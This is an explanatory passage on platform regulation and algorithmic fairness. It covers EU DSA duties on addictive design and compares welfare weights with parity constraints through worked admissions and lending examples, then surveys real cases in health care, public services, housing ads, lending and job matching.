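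None of them sets a floor on welfare. Legislators left the DSA's duties open partly so that they would still work when technology changed. A more specific law passed ten years ago might have regulated notifications and missed infinite video. Risks also vary between services, and the companies hold most of the data needed to find them. According to UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, the evidence is likely to grow as researchers use their new access to data. Any floor chosen today could therefore turn out to be set at the wrong level.

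Companies can also find ways around numerical limits. Meta's two-hour limit does not count videos of 22 minutes or more, so the settlement has to deny that exemption to compilations of short clips and videos padded with silence. A target for user satisfaction would be even harder to protect from manipulation, because a platform could choose which users to survey and when.

Morgan argues, however, that the DSA may be too vague to support the demands the Commission is now making. Under European law, an authority can punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough that the company could foresee what it required. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and Morgan doubts that Meta could have worked out from them that autoplay had to be off by default. If the courts agree, years of enforcement could achieve nothing, even if the harm is real. Morgan thinks that, in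 the meantime, the preliminary findings mainly serve as an opening offer in a largely private negotiation.

This objection seems stronger against the Commission's specific design demands than against its complaints about risk assessment. A platform asked to assess risks to mental well-being should probably have expected to look at how long children use it at night. Dittmer, who is far more sympathetic to the Commission's aims, also criticises the law because it makes regulators prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants companies to be required to prove that their designs are safe.

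Free expression is also a concern in Europe. Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, but a company that can be fined only for showing too much has a reason to remove harmless posts. The danger is smaller for a rule on autoplay, which treats all subjects alike, than for one on rabbit holes, which requires the platform to decide which subjects are dangerous when repeated. Some people watch videos about depression for company. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made readers lonelier, and limiting these videos could have a similar effect.

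The largest platforms can evidently afford audits and risk reports, and both the DSA and the AI Act spare smaller firms their heaviest duties. The burden on users deserves more attention. Under Meta's settlement, new users whose age Meta has not assessed after 14 days get the restrictions for teenagers, even if they are adults. Rules that removed personalisation for everyone could be much worse for users, as the large drop in use in Kalra's experiment suggests.

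The European Commission could keep the open-ended duty and still tell companies more about what it expects. Article 35(3) allows it to issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation. It already has guidelines on protecting minors, made under a different article. Because of these, the Commission could ask for a specific change in its July 2026 findings about TikTok, that posts from minors' public accounts be visible by default only to people the minor has accepted.

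Guidelines on addictive design could start with measurements and set thresholds later. For example, every large platform could report how much minors use it at night, how many similar videos the most exposed 1% of users see in a row, and how satisfied a random sample of users are a day after a session. If TikTok's first two figures were three times Instagram's, the Commission would have a much better basis for demanding a change than TikTok's own rating of "Medium".

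## How a weighted sum of accuracy and equity works

A threshold deals with one goal at a time. A planner can instead combine accuracy and equity in a single score, with a weight that sets how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in equity. Two quite different designs do this.

In the first, developers train a model to predict as accurately as it can. The planner applies welfare weights afterwards, when deciding who gets a place, a loan or a treatment. In the second, developers change the training itself by adding a penalty for differences between groups, so the model accepts larger errors in return for treating the groups more alike. The two designs are

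$$\max_t\ \sum_i w_i\,p_i\,t_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_h\ L(h)+\lambda\,\big|D_A(h)-D_B(h)\big|.$$

On the left, $p_i$ is the predicted chance that person $i$ will succeed if given a place, $w_i$ is that person's welfare weight, and $t_i$ is 1 if the person gets a place and 0 otherwise. On the right, $L(h)$ is the error of model $h$. $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the quantities the developers want to equalise between groups A and B, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap between them.

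*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes a similar choice for a mortgage lender. The lender can predict who will repay and then choose the loans that maximise welfare, or it can train a model on a weighted sum of prediction error and welfare. The first approach works with any standard predictive model. The second works only if the developers can solve the combined training problem efficiently.

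### Two hundred places

Suppose a college nursing course has 200 places and 350 applicants from two groups. Group A has 100 people with a predicted 0.8 chance of finishing the course and 100 with a 0.6 chance. Group B, which has historically had less access to college, has 50 people with a 0.7 chance and 100 with a 0.5 chance.

With equal weights, the college admits applicants in order of their chances of finishing. It takes the 100 strongest from A, the 50 strongest from B, and 50 of the 100 weaker applicants from A. On average, 145 of them (80 + 35 + 30) will finish.

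Now suppose the planner counts each graduate from B as $w$ graduates from A. A weaker applicant from B then scores $0.5w$, and ranks above A's weaker applicants once $w$ exceeds 1.2 and above A's stronger ones once $w$ exceeds 1.6.

| Weight on B | Places for A | Places for B | Expected to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | 150 | 50 | 145 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Above 1.6 | 50 | 150 | 125 |

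Admissions stay the same as the weight rises from 1 to 1.19, and then 50 places move from group A to group B between 1.19 and 1.21. At about 1.14, B's stronger applicants begin to rank above A's stronger ones, but all of them already have places. A planner could therefore announce a weight of 1.15, sincerely believing that it favours group B, and still admit the same people as before. The jumps would be smaller if the applicants' chances were more spread out.

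The number of graduates lost per extra place also rises as B receives more places. The first 50 extra places for B reduce the number of graduates by five, or 0.1 per place, and the next 50 reduce it by another fifteen, or 0.3 per place.

### Why the planner trains the same predictor

The predicted chances are the same in every row of that table. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this holds generally when a planner controls both the predictor and the decisions, a result they call equity irrelevance. However much the planner cares about group B, it trains the most accurate predictor it can and then sets a different cut-off for each group. With a weight of 1.4, for example, the college admits members of B with a chance of 0.5 and turns away members of A with a chance of 0.6.

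A planner who wants more graduates from B still needs to know which members of B are likely to graduate, and hiding information from the model makes that harder. Suppose A's weaker applicants and B's stronger ones have the same grades, and the college removes group membership from the data, hoping to be fair. The model can no longer tell these 150 applicants apart, so it gives each a 0.63 chance of graduating. With equal weights, the college fills its last 100 places from them at random. About 33 places go to B instead of 50, and about 143 people graduate instead of 145.

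The result also holds when the data are biased. Suppose the college based its predictions on tutors' reports, and the tutors marked members of B down by 10 points. A planner who knows this can train on the reports, add the 10 points back, and apply the weights. In the model, planners have a reason to ignore the data only if they believe that the measured outcome carries no information about the real one.

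Correcting for the bias is hard because the planner cannot determine its size from the reports. If the true bias is 20 points and the planner corrects for 10, even perfect training on the reports leaves group B's predictions too low. The theorem shows that biased data are no reason to train a worse predictor, but it gives no way to measure the bias.

The planner also has to be free to use different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may forbid. American colleges, for instance, can no longer take race into account in admissions. The predictor also has to be flexible enough to fit both groups at once. If it isn't, the planner's weights do matter in training, as they do in Sadi and colleagues' auction.

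### What a penalty in training does

The second design can lead to the same admissions as the first. In the college example, the average predicted chance is 0.70 in group A and 0.57 in group B. Suppose the penalty is large enough to make the averages equal, and the model can use group membership. If training minimises squared error, lowering every prediction for A by about 0.06 and raising every prediction for B by about 0.08 equalises the averages with the least added error. B's weaker applicants, now at 0.58, then rank above A's weaker ones, now at 0.54. The college admits 100 people from B and expects 140 graduates, just as it would with a weight of 1.4.

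But the predictions are now false, which matters if the college uses them for anything else. Suppose it offers tutoring to everyone with a predicted chance below 0.55. It would then offer tutoring to the weaker members of A, whose real chance is 0.6, but not to the weaker members of B, whose real chance is 0.5.

If the model cannot use group membership, the penalty can do more damage. To bring the groups' average predictions together, the model has to make less use of any fact that differs between the groups, even if the fact predicts success. In the extreme case, it predicts the overall average, 0.64, for everyone, which leaves the college to choose applicants at random. Random selection would admit about 86 people from B and produce about 129 graduates, which is worse on both counts than admitting 100 people from B and getting 140 graduates.

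A penalty on differences also ignores how well off people are. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares two models that affect five people. The first gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and the second gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Someone who looked only at equality would choose the first, although four of the five people are better off under the second and the other loses only 0.02.

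Heidari and colleagues instead propose training for accuracy subject to a minimum level of welfare. They measure welfare by raising each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and adding the results, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. With a power of one half (the square root), the average is 0.89 for the equal model and 1.00 for the unequal one. When two models have the same total benefit, though, the more equal one scores higher, so the measure still rewards equality.

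### When a stricter rule hurts both groups

A lender could also meet a parity rule by lending less to everyone. Suppose it sorts applicants into three bands by credit score and has to use the same cut-off for both groups. It wants to make as few mistakes as possible, where a mistake is refusing someone who would repay or lending to someone who would not.

| Score | Would repay, group A | Would repay, group B | Would default |
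|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Medium | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| Low | 10 | 30 | 200 |

Without a parity rule, the lender accepts the high and medium bands. It makes 65 mistakes and lends to 90% of the people in A who would repay and 70% of those in B. Now a regulator requires the two percentages to be within 10 points of each other. Lending to everyone would meet the rule but lead to 225 defaults. The lender instead lends only to the high band, which also meets the rule and results in 110 mistakes. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but the lender now lends to only 50% of the people in A who would repay and 45% of those in B.

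In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study the linear support vector machine, a common model that separates people into two classes with a straight boundary. They prove that whenever a parity limit affects the model's decisions, some tightening of the limit leaves neither group better off. In some cases, a tighter limit makes both groups worse off.

The theorem shows that the problem can arise but doesn't establish how often it does. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by how many of its members get a positive decision, which is questionable for lending, because a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off. In the example, the stricter rule refuses 65 good borrowers but also prevents 20 defaults. The lender could do less harm if it were allowed to treat the groups differently. It could turn away a quarter of A's applicants in the medium band, which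 would lower A's percentage to 80 and leave B's at 70. This would meet the rule without changing the number of loans B gets.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Algorithm Design* that the information available determines whether anyone could reasonably want a rule that makes both groups worse off. They measure accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the gap between the two rates. An algorithm is on their fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm reduces one of these three quantities without increasing another.

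One example from Liang and colleagues works like a medical test with two possible results. Following the test gives the wrong answer for 25% of one group and 33% of the other. Since the test is more informative about the first group, that group does better even under the rule that is best for the second. They call such information group-skewed. The only way to equalise the error rates using this test alone is to make both 50%, for example by ignoring the result and tossing a coin. Both groups then get many more wrong answers, but this outcome is still on the frontier because no other achievable pair of error rates has so small a gap.

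Information is group-balanced if each group does better than the other under its own best rule. This might happen if the doctor has two tests, each informative about a different group. The planner can then close the gap by moving from one group's best rule towards the other's, which helps one group and hurts the other. In this case, a policy that harms both groups is never on the frontier, so no planner who cares about fairness and accuracy has a reason to choose it. The published version of the paper, by Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), still centres on this condition.

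Telling the algorithm which group a patient belongs to also limits the harm. In the first example, a planner determined to close the gap could keep the second group's error rate at 33% and deliberately raise the first group's to match. This helps nobody, but it doesn't hurt the group that was already worse off. Most people would probably still reject it, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose more equal payments even when this left everyone with less.

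These results become more complicated when a regulator can restrict the inputs but a company that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Banning any other useful input makes every regulator in the model worse off if the company may use group membership, but can sometimes help if it may not. For example, Liang and colleagues suggest that some regulators might want to exclude test scores from college admissions if colleges cannot consider race. A regulator should therefore be careful about judging bans one at a time, because the effect of banning one input can depend on whether another is already banned.

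### Welfare and parity can require opposite decisions

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show that a parity rule is not a rough way of expressing strong welfare weights. They compare a planner who maximises welfare with one who maximises accuracy subject to equalised odds. This rule requires that people who need treatment have the same chance of getting it in both groups, and likewise for people who don't need it.

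Suppose two groups are the same size. In the first, 80% of people need a treatment, and in the second, 20% do. The doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to. Patients benefit from the right decision, whether that is to treat them or not.

A planner who maximises welfare treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The decision is right for 80% of each group, so the groups are equally well off. But this breaks the equalised-odds rule as badly as possible, because sick people in the first group always get treatment and sick people in the second never do. To comply, the doctor has to treat the same share of each group. If that share is half, the decision is right for only 50% of each group. If the doctor treats everyone, the decision is right for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

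Caring more about equality doesn't bring the two planners closer. The more weight Liang and Lu's welfare planner puts on whichever group is worse off, the more it objects to the parity rule. Loosening the rule doesn't help either, unless the regulator loosens it enough to permit a difference of any size.

The two approaches can agree. If 80% of each group needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both planners. But Liang and Lu prove that for any welfare planner and any planner who uses one of four common parity rules, there is some population for which the two choose differently.

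The parity rule in this example addresses a concern that the welfare calculation leaves out. A sick person in the second group has no chance of treatment, purely because of their group, and could fairly complain about that. Liang and Lu conclude that supporters of parity rules need some justification other than the claim that people would choose such rules if they did not know which group they would be born into. They do not conclude that the rules are wrong. In this case, examining the patients would also help, because most of the conflict comes from having no information except group membership.

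### What weights cannot reach

A weighted sum also has a mathematical limitation. Suppose a regulator is comparing three models.

| Model | Accuracy | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 40 |
| Second | 84 | 60 |
| Third | 80 | 90 |

All three models are on the Pareto frontier. Suppose the score is accuracy plus $w$ times equity. The second model beats the first only if $84+60w > 90+40w$, which requires $w$ above 0.3. It beats the third only if $84+60w > 80+90w$, which requires $w$ below about 0.13. No weight meets both conditions. As $w$ rises past 0.2, the choice switches directly from the first model to the third.

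A floor of 50 on equity does select the second model, because the floor rules out the first model and the second is more accurate than the third. A regulator who thinks that equity below 50 is unacceptable and that accuracy matters most above that level cannot express this view with any weight.

The exception is when the company can mix models at random. If it uses the first model for half of its decisions and the third for the other half, and if both scores average, accuracy is 85 and equity is 65, which beats the second model on both goals. With an equity floor of 50, the company would do better still by using the third model for only a fifth of its decisions, which gives an accuracy of 88 and an equity of exactly 50. Mixing therefore takes the second model off the frontier, so it is not a flaw that the weighted sum never selects it. Liang and colleagues allow algorithms to randomise, and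 they prove that weighted sums can then trace out their whole frontier.

Even so, a weight does not determine the mixture. At $w=0.2$, the shadow price of the floor, the first model, the third model and every mixture of them score 98. In the college example, a planner who wants 75 places to go to group B can likewise get them only by setting the weight at exactly 1.2 and then deciding how to break the ties, so it is much simpler to require at least 75 places for B.

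Mixing models at random is easy enough for a feed that makes thousands of small choices, but a college applicant might reasonably object to losing a place because a random number sent the application to the stricter model. Some regulators would reject this use of mixing, however good the average results were.

Weights and floors also behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the college uses a weight of 1.3, and next year the chance of finishing among B's weaker applicants falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Their weighted score drops to 0.585, below the 0.6 of A's weaker applicants, and B's places fall from 100 to 50. A floor of 100 places would prevent this, but keeping those 50 places for B would now mean 7.5 fewer graduates instead of 5 fewer. As with a charge and a floor on a feed, the planner has to choose whether to accept uncertainty about how many places B gets or about how many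 graduates are lost.

### Does the score have to be a sum?

In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) argues that anyone who cares about both accuracy and fairness should combine them in a weighted sum. The argument adapts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Each measure that matters, such as accuracy or equity, is represented by an imaginary judge who cares only about that measure. Kinney's main assumption is that if every judge is indifferent between two gambles, the overall score should rate them equally. It follows that the overall score must be a weighted sum of the judges' utilities.

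Two gambles show what this assumption involves. The first is a coin toss between a model with accuracy 90 and equity 40 and a model with accuracy 80 and equity 90. The second is a coin toss between a model that scores 90 on both and a model with accuracy 80 and equity 40. The accuracy judge faces the same odds of 90 and 80 in both gambles, and the equity judge faces the same odds of 90 and 40, so Kinney's assumption requires us to be indifferent between the gambles. But someone might well prefer the first, because the second has an even chance of producing a model with the lower score on both measures.

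Kinney discusses a related objection by the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who argue that a group should care about how things turn out and not only about how they look beforehand. Kinney accepts that this has force when the judges represent real people, since one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. But Kinney replies that the judges here are imaginary, and nobody is wronged when an imaginary accuracy enthusiast does badly. This reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the preference for the first gamble, which has nothing to do with wronging anybody. Kinney also allows the sum to include terms that depend on several measures at once. Such terms would accommodate the preference, but they would make the conclusion much weaker, because a sum that can contain any combination of measures rules out very little.

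The theorem is also less restrictive than it seems because it adds up utilities, which need not rise in proportion to the measures. A planner who sees no benefit in raising equity above 60 can treat any higher value as 60. The third model in the table then scores $80+60w$ and the second scores $84+60w$, so the second wins for any weight above 0.3. A weighted sum can therefore act much like a floor, provided the planner decides in advance where extra equity stops being valuable.

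The result of a weighted sum depends as much on the scales used to measure accuracy and fairness as on their weights. Kinney illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which the news organisation ProPublica found to be unfair to Black defendants. Kinney gives COMPAS two scores for accuracy and one for fairness, the last based on a gap of 14.5 percentage points between Black defendants and others in one type of error. If utility is 1 divided by the size of the error or gap, fairness gets 6.90 and the accuracy measures get 2.18 and 1.35. Someone who cared only about this kind of fairness would then rate COMPAS more highly than someone who cared only about accuracy. If the utility of fairness is instead the logarithm of 6.90, the same tool gets 1.93 for fairness, below the better of its two accuracy scores. A company that reports "50% accuracy, 50%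 fairness" therefore tells readers very little unless it also discloses how it measures each.

### Who chooses the weights

Officials can choose the weights directly. Kinney thinks this kind of choice calls for deliberation and that nobody can derive the answer from first principles. The method assumes that officials have the authority to decide and, more doubtfully, that they understand what their weights will do. An official who wants to help group B might propose a weight of 1.1 without realizing that it changes nothing. It would be better to show officials the three rows of the college table and ask them to choose one. An official who picks the middle row values an extra place for B at 0.1 of a graduate or more, but less than 0.3, though they have probably never thought about it in those terms.

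Surveys are a second method. For *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) asked 429 residents of Mexico in 2023 which kinds of household should get cash from the government and which results mattered most. They looked for the point where a person is indifferent between two options. For instance, someone indifferent between giving 100 pesos to a poor household and 150 to a richer one values each peso to the poor household 1.5 times as much. The method assumes that people answer hypothetical questions as they would real ones, and that the sample represents everyone affected. It also assumes that the majority's view should prevail, which is awkward when the weights are supposed to protect a minority.

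The third method is to infer the weights from a government's past decisions, which requires knowing how much each group gained from them. Suppose the college gave 100 places to group B. If a degree is worth the same to everyone, the college's weight on B must have been between 1.2 and 1.6. But if a degree is worth 1.5 times as much to members of B, the same admissions imply a weight between 0.8 and about 1.07, so the college may have had no preference for B.

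Björkegren and colleagues did this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month on average. Its administrators ranked households by a poverty score. They also phased the programme in at random, starting with 320 villages and leaving 186 until later, which let the researchers estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households.

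Indigenous households ranked much higher than others. If every household had gained equally from the programme, this would imply that their weight was about 80% higher. But indigenous households gained considerably more than others. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated that their implied weight was about 16% lower than that of other households, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 20% lower.

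Other preferences remained after the adjustment. Each extra member raised a household's implied weight by about 11%, and halving its income raised the weight by about 14%. A household whose head had finished middle school had about half the weight of one whose head had not. The Mexicans surveyed also prioritized poorer, larger and less educated households, which makes these estimates more believable.

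The method needs some strong assumptions. At least one characteristic has to affect how much a household gains without affecting how much the government values that household. Otherwise, weights alone could explain any ranking, whatever the gains. Björkegren and colleagues use characteristics such as the children's sex, which probably did not influence the government's priorities but did help predict the programme's effects. The method also omits unmeasured benefits, so if the government cared about one, such as nutrition, that concern would wrongly appear in the estimates as a preference for certain households.

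The weights a policy implies can also differ from the ones its designers had in mind. PROGRESA's designers ranked households before anyone had measured the programme's effects, so they may not have known that indigenous households would gain more. Björkegren and colleagues see this as a use for the method, since officials who dislike the implied weights can change the ranking. They also calculate which households should have come first under other priorities. A government that cared only about school attendance, for example, should have put richer households first, while one that cared only about consumption should have favoured indigenous households.

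The same reasoning applies to systems whose makers never thought about welfare weights. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (Hu and Chen, 2018), the implied weight is inversely proportional to what a person would gain. If a loan is worth 10 to a poor applicant and 5 to a rich one, a lender that treats equal credit scores equally is acting as if the rich applicant's utility counted twice as much. The lender may be aiming only for profit, but it allocates loans as if it were maximising utility with those weights.

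Whichever method a planner uses, the weights apply to estimates of how much people gain, which are usually much less precise than forecasts of revenue or repayment. Rolf and co-authors study this problem in systems that balance profit against welfare. Suppose half of the variation in a set of welfare estimates is noise, and the true gains and the noise both follow a bell curve. Households estimated to gain 10 more than average will then actually gain only 5 more, on average. A planner who ranks households by the raw estimates will prefer one of these to a household with a reliable estimate of 6 more than average, and will usually be wrong. The planner can correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average before applying any weights, and pulling noisier estimates further. Reducing the weight on welfare for every household would work less well, because it would also discount the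 reliable estimates.

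## Whether weighting has made decisions fairer

Few organisations publish the welfare weights they use, if they use any, so the evidence from real decisions is mostly indirect. It comes from cases where someone changed what a model predicts, set different cut-offs for different groups, or adjusted scores while a system was running.

### Health care

The best-known case is a healthcare algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment in a care programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

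The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less reason to trust the people providing it. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, without using race. Only the outcome they predicted was different. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

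| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from the first model to the third nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Whether this reduced accuracy depends on the programme's purpose, because the third model is worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. The later improvability test on hospital data showed the same pattern.

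A welfare weight on the old target could have brought in as many Black patients, but it would have chosen different people. Suppose the hospital enrols anyone with a predicted cost above $15,000. One Black patient has six chronic illnesses but a predicted cost of only $8,000, because the nearest clinic is hard to reach. Another has three illnesses and a predicted cost of $12,000. If the hospital multiplies Black patients' scores by 1.5, these become $12,000 and $18,000, so only the healthier patient is enrolled. No single weight can reverse their order, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. The weight also doesn't help a White patient who is sick but lives far from a clinic. A model that predicts illness can rank all these patients better without requiring the hospital to treat anyone differently because of race.

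The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own records of 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This target is a weighted objective, but it weights outcomes instead of groups.

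Human judgement had corrected much less. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. These figures describe who would get a place, on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. They don't measure whether anybody's health improved.

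### Public services

Different cut-offs for different groups are closer to the welfare weights of the nursing-course example. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested them on data from four settings:

- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
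- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site

The researchers measured equity by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. Before any adjustment, recall was very unequal. In Johnson County, it was 40% to 100% higher for White people than for Black people in the models the researchers would have chosen. They then set a separate cut-off for each group so that recall was equal and the total number of places stayed the same. They chose the cut-offs using past data and tested them on later data, as a real agency would have to.

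The gaps shrank considerably, and in Johnson County recall for Black and White people became nearly equal. Accuracy, measured as the share of selected people who were in need, changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings.

A loss this small is less surprising than it sounds, because when help is scarce, there are usually many people in every group who need it and just miss the cut-off. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 30 of them from one group to another. If the people who lose places had a 50% chance of being in need, and those who gain them have a 45% chance, the programme reaches on average 1.5 fewer people in need, which is 0.3% of its places.

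The researchers expect larger losses when a programme has places for many more people, or when the model predicts much less well for one group. Reliable results are also harder to get for small groups. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of those in the Johnson County data, varied more from year to year. These tests used historical records, so they don't show whether using the predictions would improve people's outcomes. Wisconsin's dropout predictions were accurate but did not clearly lead to more graduations.

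### Advertising

Meta's system for housing advertisements shows what can happen when equity is quantified. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2022, alleging that its algorithms showed housing ads disproportionately to some groups, and the parties settled at once. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. More importantly, it promised to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

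The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it, meaning everyone the advertiser targeted who had recently been active on Meta's platforms. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares. If women receive 50% of all the ads shown to the targeted audience but 60% of the views of one housing ad, men's share is also off by 10 points, and the variance is 10%. The settlement sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay within each limit:

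| Views of the ad | Race variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% | Gender variance up to 5% | Gender variance up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | 56.8% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 90.2% |
| 1,000 or more | 61.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |

Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and zip codes.

Meta meets these targets by changing bids. Ads compete in an auction for each view, and an ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the chance that the user will respond, plus a mark for quality. An ad with a bid of 2, a response rate of 5% and a quality mark of 0.02 scores 0.12 and loses to a rival with 0.14. If women have seen too little of this ad, the system might multiply its bid by 1.3 for users like this one, and the ad then wins with 0.15. The multiplier acts as a weight that changes during the campaign, much like $\lambda$ in constrained training.

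Judged by its compliance targets, the system works. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the outside reviewer had verified the company's compliance. In a later report covering September to December, the reviewer, Guidehouse, found that 81.3% of ads met the looser limit on race and 58.8% met the stricter one, against targets of 80.1% and 56.8%. Meta exceeded the targets by 1.2 and 2 percentage points, as we would expect of a company with no reason to do more than the minimum.

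*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system using 36 pairs of identical ads with a budget of $20 each. The researchers labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. These results probably make the system look slightly better than it is, because the researchers had no access to Meta's baseline and estimated it from the ads the system had adjusted.

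The system made ad delivery more equitable, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with it switched on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The researchers also examined an ad for a hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of it.

The settlement's measure also has gaps. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly equal. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many views the ad receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the 81% target by adjusting only the smaller ads, leaving most views unadjusted. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse would have trouble noticing, since Meta supplies the data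 and pays for the review.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with much weaker results. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. This comparison used only one ad, but it suggests that the legal targets made a difference. Those targets applied for a limited time, and the Justice Department announced court oversight only until 27 June 2026.

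### Lending

Upstart, an American online lending platform, uses machine learning to predict who will repay. In 2020 a consumer group reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay more for a loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

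The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones. It then looked for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that would narrow the gap and still predict repayment about as well. The final report, from March 2024, describes an impasse over how close the accuracy had to be. The monitor proposed accepting an alternative if its accuracy was within the margin of statistical uncertainty around the current model's, but Upstart did not agree.

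Both positions are understandable. Suppose the current model ranks borrowers correctly 80% of the time, give or take 1 percentage point, and a fairer one does so 79.6% of the time. The monitor could argue that nobody can be sure the fairer model is worse, so there is no good reason to keep the current one. The lender could reply that 79.6% is still the best estimate of the fairer model's accuracy, and that even a small drop in accuracy costs a lot of money over hundreds of thousands of loans.

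The lender also has a statistical point. If both models are tested on the same loans, much of the uncertainty affects them equally and cancels out, so the difference in accuracy might be 0.4 points, give or take only 0.1. With enough data, almost any loss of accuracy becomes statistically certain, so a rule based on uncertainty will reject nearly every alternative. It would be more useful to state the trade-off directly, for example as the number of extra defaults for every hundred extra loans to Black applicants who repay. Someone would still have to decide how many extra defaults are acceptable, which is the same value judgement as choosing a welfare weight.

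### Job matching

The French public employment service has tested a different kind of weighting. Its existing method recommends vacancies that fit what jobseekers say they want. Occupation and skills each have about 33% of the weight, and the wage has under 7%. A newer model predicts which vacancies would lead to a hire. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) argue that neither is enough, because a recommendation is worth little unless the jobseeker both wants the job and has a chance of getting it.

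They derive a score that multiplies the two considerations instead of adding them:

$$\text{score} = p \times \big[-\log(1-a)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the chance of being hired after applying, and $a$ is the chance that the person will apply, which is higher for jobs they value more. Suppose one vacancy has $p = 2\%$ and $a = 5\%$, and another has $p = 6\%$ and $a = 2\%$. The first scores about 0.0010 and the second about 0.0012, so the second should rank higher even though the jobseeker finds it less attractive.

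The researchers ran two randomised experiments in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, with 18,947 jobseekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. Each jobseeker received a list of ten vacancies. In the first experiment, an even mixture of the two rankings raised clicks by about 15% over the preference-based list. In the second, a new model trained on hires, preferences and past applications roughly doubled the number of applications.

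It is too early to say that this helped people find work. The first experiment led to only three hires, and in the second, fewer than one in a thousand recommendations from the preference-based list led to a hire. Bied and colleagues therefore estimate welfare from their model, and by that estimate the new recommendations are close to the best possible. The estimate treats applications as evidence of what people want, which is safer than treating clicks that way because applying for a job takes some effort.

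The experiments also test efficiency rather than equity. The welfare measure counts every jobseeker equally and ignores competition between applicants. If the system sends 50 people to the same vacancy, 49 will not get the job, and the weakest candidates may lose most. The researchers leave fairness between groups to future work.

### When a loan does the borrower harm

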